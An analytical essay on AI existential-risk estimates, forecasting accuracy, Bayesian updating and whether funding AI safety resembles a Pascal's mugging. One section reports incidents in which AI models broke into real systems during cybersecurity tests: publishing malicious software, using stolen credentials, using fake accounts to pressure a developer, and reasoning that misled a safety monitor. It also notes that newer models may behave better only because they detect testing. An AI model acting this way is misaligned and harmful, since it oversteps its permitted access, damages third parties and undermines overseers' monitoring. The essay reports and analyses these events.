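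Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability below that minimum, and on those questions F's average advantage is itself roughly of size ε. Across all questions, the advantage is therefore roughly ε², or one in 10,000. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). That has to be much smaller than F's advantage:

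√(0.1 / N) ≪ ε², which makes N roughly 1 / ε⁴ = 100 million

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimates of rare risks are "empirically undetectable".

That is too strong, because most of the luck in this example comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events whose true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about such events, about 1,000 are enough. Larger exaggerations can be detected with even fewer questions. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, another gives each a one in a million chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 0.99^300, or about 5%, if the first person is right, and almost 100% if the second is.

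So a few hundred questions about rare events could be enough to test whether someone habitually exaggerates small risks. But someone who is very good at estimating the risk of dam failures could still be very bad at estimating the risk from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill may not carry over, is therefore more important.

### Who answers, and how they are asked

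Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the cause, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. If a forecaster always favored incumbents, the results of a few elections would reveal the bias, but there is hardly any evidence that could correct a bias about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they joined these communities.

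Selection bias may have skewed AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which found a median of 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to take existential risk for granted. Another researcher took part and regretted it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, and that AI Impacts had invited people from more conferences than before. But inviting more people doesn't remove the bias if skeptics are still less likely to reply, and only 15% of those reached did. Nobody has measured the size of this bias.

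The wording of the question may matter even more. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median college graduate gave a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of those medians must be far off. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but most also answer in percentages.

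titotal also describes a "humility bias". Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a supereruption in the next 50 years, and so put the chance at 5%. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People who answer 5% because they feel unsure about AI could be making the same mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another bias that isn't a problem for expected-value estimates. They think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who wrongly says an event has no chance of happening. In a footnote, they explain more precisely that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, and suggest that the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes. But the mean is the right figure for an expected-value estimate, as the earlier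 example of the two games showed.

### Whether a government can do without a number

People who work on forecasting replied that refusing to state a probability doesn't make the risk zero. A funder who accepts the other inputs in the running example but still prefers bednets is acting as if the baseline risk were below about 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a view of the risk when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make existential catastrophe more likely. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus responded by asking how much more likely restrictions would make it.

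The same reply includes an example of why numbers help. One person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, and another thinks it is 10%. If AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day, the first person would move to one in 1,000 and the second to 10.2%. Their reactions differ because the first gave such an attack a 1% chance and the second gave it an 80% chance. But the first person's numbers turn out to be inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already gives:

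1% × 0.1% = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times the risk the person started with. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely", so the example supports stating numbers more strongly than intended.

Numbers can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about 1,000 times lower.

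Another reply is that uncertainty can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be worthwhile if the risk is high. This is a good reply to anyone who treats weak evidence as a reason to assume AI is safe. But as the volcano example shows, uncertainty raises the estimate only if there is some reason to take the higher possibility seriously. Thorstad's objection to unsupported probabilities also applies here.

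Neither reply addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must be able to explain their reasons. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models openly, those who lost out could fairly ask for more justification than a survey of forecasters. They could accept that the risk isn't zero and that uncertainty can raise it, but still reasonably reject the 5%.

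A better answer is that governments have to justify harmful inaction too. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death, people can ask why the government allows it, and they can reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible. This still doesn't justify any particular restriction, because the government would need to give reasons that people on both sides could examine. A median forecast is a poor reason of that kind, and published test results and documented accidents are much better. The objection is also weaker for policies that restrict nobody, such as paying for safety research.

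### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three results are scores on tests for AI models.

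| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as closer to a single result, about 2.5 times as likely under the experts' probabilities.

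The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better record on AI may come more from a general expectation of fast progress than from special knowledge.

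Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups clearly outperformed members of the public, but they didn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Expecting little change therefore worked well on most subjects but badly on AI.

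Other forecasters had already made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Together, these results are good evidence against a skeptical prior about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because none of the questions tested whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

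In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' wrong predictions about AI are therefore little reason to dismiss their 0.38% estimate for extinction, and their good general record is little reason to prefer it to the experts' 3%. A weak correlation might still exist but be hidden, since 38 questions give only a noisy measure of each person's skill.

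More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by nine to one if he says so, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

### How strong new evidence has to be

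People who start with very different priors can still calculate how much evidence they would need to change their minds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | catastrophe is coming) / P(evidence | no catastrophe is coming)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A probability of 0.38% corresponds to odds of 0.0038, and 5% corresponds to odds of 0.0526. To move from 0.38% to 5%, someone needs evidence that is about 14 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

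| From | To | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38%, superforecasters on extinction | 5% | 14 |
| 2.13%, superforecasters on the death of a tenth of humanity | 5%, LEAP experts on the same event | 2.4 |
| 0.12%, the skeptics in the group of 22 | 20%, the worried participants | 210 |
| 0.12% | 0.3%, where AI safety matches bednets | 2.5 |
| One in a million | 1% | 10,000 |

The skeptics would need very strong evidence to agree with the worried participants, but only modest evidence to change where they donate, if they accept the other inputs in the running example. Someone who starts at a probability of one in a million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to make the same change.

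An observation is strong evidence of AI catastrophe only if it would be unlikely in a world where AI turns out fine. If it had at least a 50% chance of happening in such a world, its likelihood ratio can't be above 2, however alarming it looks. A ratio of 14 requires a chance of no more than about 7%, and a ratio of 10,000 requires no more than 0.01%.

The reason for the low prior also matters. Suppose two people both put the risk at one in a million. The first thinks the chance that anyone builds very advanced AI this century is only one in 10,000, but that the chance of catastrophe if someone does is 1%. The second is sure that someone will build it and thinks the risk would then be one in a million. If very advanced AI arrives, the first person's estimate rises by a factor of 10,000, to 1%, while the second person's doesn't change.

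Real forecasters are somewhere between these two. When superforecasters assumed that AI could replace human labor by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%. Evidence that only shows such AI is coming should therefore raise their median estimate by a factor of about 4.5 at most, though AI that arrives decades before 2070 might be more dangerous because people would have less time to prepare. LEAP's figures for rapid progress imply a factor of about two. These factors are approximate, since medians need not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they suggest that news about capabilities can't close the largest gaps in the table.

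### AI progress in 2026

The most important recent evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. From August to October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Researchers worry that if AI helps improve AI, progress could become much faster than people expect or can supervise.

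The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have at the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than the best human team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

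A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is strong evidence against the model. If a rival model had predicted the result with certainty, its odds relative to the first model would rise by a factor of more than 25. But the speed-up is an estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Before METR's report, the AI Futures Project's own scenario had overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

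Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The forecasts that other people revised after reading the report aren't independent of it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several of these people, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

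All this evidence is about capability. Lifland and colleagues also believe that companies are not on track to make such systems safe, but METR's estimate of the speed of research doesn't show that. METR treats capability and risk as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

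METR's findings also have the problem with public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that restricted AI because of this report would be asking people to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

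Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is a potentially superintelligent species. Someone who accepts that comparison could believe that research is speeding up and still expect people to stay in control of AI.

### Models that broke into real systems

Evidence about how AI systems behave is more relevant to whether they would be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

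The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It published malicious software in the public repository that most Python programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

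Anthropic found that models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and kept pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Its pre-release checks hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Scenarios in which AI takes over usually require more than what happened in these incidents. Anthropic found that the models never pursued goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. One model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, but most of those transcripts came from settings where the model may have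 had no chance to do similar damage, so the low rate isn't very reassuring. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In a simulated version of the test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement is weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

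These incidents are most relevant to the third premise in Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use. If someone raised that premise from 40% to 60% because of them, Carlsmith's 5.1% would become 7.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A ratio much above 2 is hard to defend, because even if people eventually learn to control AI, some model was always fairly likely to do something reckless along the way, especially in a test of its hacking ability with the usual safeguards turned off. The incidents would be much stronger evidence if the models had pursued goals of their own or resisted being stopped.

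Suppose someone nevertheless gives the incidents a ratio of 2 and the evidence of faster progress the full 4.5, which together multiply the odds by nine. A prior of 0.38% then rises to about 3.3%, still short of 5%. If someone started at one in a million because they doubted that AI would ever become dangerous, however capable, the evidence of faster progress doesn't change their estimate, and the incidents raise it only to two in a million.

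## The probability that one actor makes the difference

Even if the baseline risk is high, a donor's money may be very unlikely to change the outcome. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates this with a story. At the end of time, God will toss a coin, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that ten bajillion people's fates depend on the coin. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

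That answer shouldn't persuade anyone to pay, because the 50% is the baseline risk, and the chance that paying changes the result is still one in a bajillion. The story would be just as unconvincing without God, if a stranger offered to deflect an asteroid that had a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

Price's reply that the probabilities of disaster are far from tiny is therefore not enough for someone deciding where to give or work. But Thornley rejects the view that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, on the grounds that the chance that "you" avert a catastrophe is high, or at least high enough. Thornley's reasons are that the outcome is still open and that most readers are no more than about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

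Thornley doesn't estimate the probability, and the number of introductions between a person and a leader isn't enough to calculate it. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 10,000, but with a 1% chance at each step, that falls to one in 100 million. The leader would still have to do something that averts the catastrophe, and many other people are just as close to the same leaders and want something else. Thornley's argument is a good reason to reject a probability of one in a bajillion, but it leaves a very wide range of possible values.

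### What a $10,000 gift does

In the running example, $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so a $10,000 gift has a one in 10 billion chance if the effect is proportional to spending. If the baseline risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, the gift's chance is one in 200 million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* warns that people who reason about chances near one in a billion confuse themselves more than they learn. That is less of a problem here because nobody has to judge the small number directly. It is calculated from the one in 100,000 estimate and the assumption of proportionality, and is as reliable as they are.

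*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes how people chose the thresholds below which they ignore probabilities. The naturalist Buffon used 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet used 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for a 47-year-old man and a 37-year-old man. Monton's threshold is roughly the chance of a coin landing tails 50 times in a row. The table shows how much a donor would have to give to reach each threshold.

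| Threshold | Gift needed, 0.1% baseline risk | Gift needed, 5% baseline risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $14 million |
| Borel, 1 in a million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | a tenth of a cent |

The $10,000 gift's probability of making the difference is far below the first three thresholds and well above Monton's. Whether a threshold excludes ordinary donations therefore depends almost entirely on which one you pick, and the reasons for picking one over another are not very strong. Buffon's man could ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk today, but the same risk every day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which he shouldn't ignore.

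Donors who think the baseline risk from AI is low enough can prefer bednets on expected value alone, without a probability threshold. At $4,000 a life, $10,000 of bednets saves 2.5 lives. The same gift to AI safety saves 0.82 expected lives among people now alive if the baseline risk is 0.1%, and 41 if it is 5%. A threshold would change the decision only in the second case.

### Where the estimates come from

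Nobody has measured how much a dollar or a career reduces the risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews possible ways to estimate this and concludes that randomized trials are impossible and natural experiments unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs and checking whether the results are plausible, using expert intuition only in moderation. Most published figures for AI still start from someone's intuition about what the whole field can achieve.

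Kosonen's comparison of three causes shows how much the quality of the inputs varies. For asteroids, she starts with a one in 150 million chance that one at least 10 kilometers wide hits Earth in the next century, and a 1% chance that such an impact causes extinction. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion and might cut the risk by 5%, so a $10,000 gift has about a one in 33,000 trillion chance of preventing extinction. For pandemics, she uses an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of a one in 22,000 risk, which gives the same gift a one in 50 trillion chance. The figure for AI safety is one in 10 billion. This is about three million times the asteroid figure, but nobody can check the 1% for AI against observations as astronomers can with much of the asteroid calculation.

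Estimates for careers vary even more. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and uses three simple models that assume a baseline risk above 20%. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, starts with a guess at how much the field will reduce the risk and divides it by the number of researchers. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, also from 2026, gives an estimate for a new graduate whose career lasts until human-level AI arrives. The probabilities for the last two papers come from multiplying their inputs.

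| Estimate | Main assumption | Chance that one career averts a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Microdooms*, diminishing returns | 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Microdooms*, constant returns | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 lowers it by 10 points | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Microdooms*, unequal researchers | The existing 350 people lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 1 in 32,000 for the median person, 1 in 3,500 on average |
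| *Expected utility gain*, low case | 1% chance that 10,000 researchers lower it by 1 point | 1 in 100 million |
| *Expected utility gain*, median case | 50% chance that 2,500 researchers lower it by 5 points | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Working on AI safety* | Each doubling of research removes 5% of a 0.75% risk | 1 in 54 million |

The highest figure is almost 30,000 times the lowest. The model with diminishing returns gives some idea why. Its results match this formula for the reduction achieved by N people:

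reduction = 20% × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

Under the formula, adding one person to a field of 350 lowers the risk by about 50 in a million, while adding one to a field of 2,500, which is closer to its size now, lowers it by only 7 in a million. The formula also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by ten percentage points, and there is no evidence of this.

A commenter on Taylor (2022), *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, pointed out that dividing the field's total effect by the number of people in it gives the average person's impact, but someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more person. In the formula above, the average over 350 people is almost six times the effect of the next person. The April 2026 estimate has the same problem. It also never multiplies by a baseline risk, so its "5%" has to mean five percentage points. If it meant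 5% of a 5% risk, the median case would fall to one in two million.

The estimate for a new graduate is more useful because its inputs are separate. After an adjustment for inexperience, the graduate contributes 1.7 years of research to a total of about 15,000. There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have done the work instead. The calculation is:

(1.7 / 15,000) / ln 2 × 5% × 0.75% × 30% ≈ 1 in 54 million

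The first part converts the research into a fraction of a doubling. The 5% comes from a forum commenter's suggestion of 5% to 10%, and the author, a university freshman, describes the 30% as a judgment call. In May 2026 the author added a correction saying that the 0.75% was supposed to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%. Using 25% would raise the chance to about one in 1.6 million, but the author warned that other inputs were probably wrong too.

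Some estimates work backwards. One starts from Ben Todd's expectation that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, and calculates how much the Fund's grants would have to reduce existential risk for this to be true. That may help a funder who shares the expectation see what it implies, but using the result as evidence for the grants would be circular.

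### How small chances add up

A common reply to the mugging charge is that many negligible acts can together make a large difference, as with voting or looking before crossing a road every day. The chance of deciding an election with n voters is roughly between 1/n and 10/n, so with more than ten million voters it is below one in a million. If everyone ignored chances that small, nobody would vote for the sake of the result. Kokotajlo (2018) thinks it is hard to find a principle that undermines the case for mainstream long-term projects but not for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

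One possible objection is that a tiny contribution might not change the probability at all. The philosophers Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong raised this about greenhouse gas emissions. But if Pₖ is the probability of catastrophe after k gifts, then:

P₀ − Pₙ = (P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ)

If a million gifts together lower the probability of an AI catastrophe, at least one of them must lower it. Suppose the gifts are $10,000 each and together lower it by one in 10,000. The average gift then lowers it by one in 10 billion. Some gifts may do much more than others, but a donor who can't tell which ones can reasonably use the average to estimate the effect of their own gift.

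Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that expected value doesn't solve every problem of this kind, because some involve infinities and others have no threshold at which the outcome gets worse. Neither exception applies to the running example, which involves a finite number of lives and a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't.

Whether the small chances are independent is more important. If a million people each have an independent one in a million chance of stopping an asteroid, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But there is still only a one in a million chance that anyone benefits when a million people pay the same mugger, because every payment depends on whether he has magic powers. Kosonen uses this difference to explain why collective reasoning needn't favor paying him.

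AI safety projects are only partly independent. Each can succeed or fail separately, but they may all rely on an assumption that turns out to be wrong. If there is an even chance that current methods are useless for very advanced AI, more funding for them can remove at most half the risk. That is a serious limit, but far less severe than in Pascal's mugging, where the chance that paying the mugger helps is minuscule.

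The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because we know how votes decide an election and that each one counts the same, but not how much safety research is enough or which of it helps. Cancer research may be a better comparison, but it produces visible advances every year, so funders can see whether the work is succeeding.

### One person or a whole government

In the discussion of Thornley's post, one commenter said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society or the US government should do, and assume that large-scale action could greatly reduce the risk. The commenter believed this assumption but didn't think it was beyond doubt. Another participant agreed that it could be left unstated for a government, but thought the equivalent assumption about one person was far too doubtful for that. This distinction seems to me to resolve most of the disagreement.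 A high baseline risk is a good reply to someone who says that a government would be falling for a mugging, but a poor reply to someone wondering whether to change careers, because it doesn't show that one person can reduce the risk.

 Someone can consistently believe that the United States should spend billions on AI safety and that their own $10,000 will almost certainly change nothing.

Scaling up the running example is not enough to estimate the effect of government spending. If every $1 billion removed 1% of the original risk, the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends as a minimum would remove 310% of it, which is impossible. The first billion would probably go to the most promising work, and later billions would achieve less.

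Jones's model avoids this problem because it uses percentage changes. Its main assumption, that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, implies that doubling the budget removes about 0.7% of the risk. That is a seventh of the 5% per doubling in the estimate for a new graduate. Jones still finds large spending worthwhile, because a government protects everyone it represents. So a government needs some reason to believe that spending lowers the risk at all, but it doesn't need to believe that each dollar is very effective.

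### Whether a threshold applies to each gift

Someone who ignores small probabilities has to decide whose probabilities to count. Kosonen describes the choice facing a donor with $10,000 by dividing the possibilities into three:

| What happens | Probability | Result of giving to AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does | about 0.1% | none |
| The gift averts the catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | everyone survives |
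| There is no catastrophe whatever the donor does | about 99.9% | none |

A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million ignores the middle row. Giving to AI safety then looks no better than doing nothing, so bednets are the better choice. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument.

She answers it with another asteroid example. Suppose five million defense systems could each fire at the asteroid at a small cost, with an independent one in a million chance of stopping it. The operators all want to stop the asteroid, but they all follow a rule of ignoring probabilities below one in 100,000, so none of them fires and it hits. Firing every system would have stopped it with a probability of more than 99%.

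To avoid this, Kosonen says, the operators would have to consider whether they together have a non-negligible chance of making the difference. They might lower their thresholds until the problem disappears, or apply one threshold to all their choices combined. But if donors to AI safety reason this way too, they should count the field's chance instead of their own, and spending $1 billion already has a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference. If collective reasoning is wrong, thresholds lead to the asteroid disaster, which makes them implausible. Either way, Kosonen concludes, ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for AI safety.

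Collective reasoning has its own problems. The operators have to know who belongs to the group, and what one of them should do can depend on choices made by strangers, perhaps even on other planets. In a comment on a forum post that summarizes Kosonen's argument, a reader objected that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the group's probability, because a donor can compare only the options they have, and "everyone gives" isn't one of them. Kosonen mentions several possible justifications, including the idea that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone accepted them and the idea that your own decision may be evidence of what similar people will decide.

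The objection is good, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold. An operator can control only one system, and refusing to fire it is still a mistake if the downside of firing is small enough. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives the right answer without a theory about groups. It seems simpler to drop the threshold when a small probability is a share of a larger one that people have good reason to accept.

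Applying the threshold to the whole group doesn't guarantee that the work passes. The one in 100,000 chance for $1 billion is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. For asteroids, even spending the full $1.2 billion would have only about a one in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction, far below every threshold in the table except Monton's. Kosonen accepts that there may be some existential risks that people can't do enough about, even together.

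### When the work might do harm

A gift could also do harm, which the discussion so far has left out. Safety research might make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development, or work on today's models might draw people away from problems that matter more for later models. Critics of the estimate for a new graduate raised both possibilities, and one argued that even useless research does harm because it takes up attention.

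Carl Shulman suggested a way to include this in feedback on Kaas's post. The value of a project is the product of two uncertain numbers. One describes whether the effect is good or bad and has a substantial chance of being negative. The other describes the scale of the effect, is always positive and has a heavy tail. In the simplest version, the first number is +1 if the project helps and −1 if it does equal harm. With a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of harm, its average is:

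0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.1

If whether the project helps or harms is independent of the size of its effect, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if it always helped. The next table applies this to the cost per life for people now alive, using the running example's estimates as the effect when the work helps.

| Chance of helping / harming | Size of the harm | Value left | Cost per life, 0.1% baseline risk | Cost per life, 5% baseline risk |
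| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0% | none | 100% | $12,000 | $240 |
| 90% / 10% | equal to the benefit | 80% | $15,000 | $300 |
| 70% / 30% | 30% of the benefit | 61% | $20,000 | $400 |
| 55% / 45% | equal | 10% | $122,000 | $2,400 |
| 53% / 47% | equal | 6% | $203,000 | $4,100 |
| 50% / 50% | equal | 0% | no benefit | no benefit |

The third row uses default values from a model by Rethink Priorities (2023) that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For a small AI project, the model also assumes a 96.4% chance of no effect. The defaults are placeholders that users can change. With these defaults, accounting for possible harm lowers the estimate only modestly, mainly because the harm is assumed to be much smaller than the benefit.

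The correction becomes severe when harm is about as likely and as large as the benefit. With a 5% baseline risk, AI safety work saves lives far more cheaply than bednets if it always helps, but the two cost about the same per life if it has a 53% chance of helping. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 53% from 50%.

A heavy tail makes the sign of the effect even more important. Suppose the scale of the effect has a 90% chance of being 1, a 9% chance of being 100 and a 1% chance of being 10,000. The average scale is about 110, so with a 55% chance of helping at every scale, the expected value is about 11. If the chance of helping is exactly 50% at every scale, the expected value is zero however large the rare effects are. If the largest effects are 55% likely to be harmful while the others are 55% likely to help, the expected value is about −9, even though the project will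 probably do good. This could happen if most safety research helps a little but a rare breakthrough mainly speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

Adding more donors doesn't solve this problem. If a million gifts support the same harmful approach, they all do harm, so the group is as likely to do harm as any one donor. Learning more about the sign can help much more than giving more money. In the 55% example, doubling the budget at best raises the project's value from 0.1 to 0.2. Learning the sign in advance would raise it to 0.55, because the donor could go ahead only if the project helps. Even a study that was right only 75% of the time would raise it to 0.3.

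## How far the case depends on a very large future

Counting future people lowers the running example's cost from about $12,000 a life to $1. The $1 figure assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will last another 10,000 centuries. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have little reason to expect such a long future, because if AI doesn't kill everyone this century, something else may well do so in the next.

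### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts with a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

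Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The project is therefore worth:

f × r × v/r = fv

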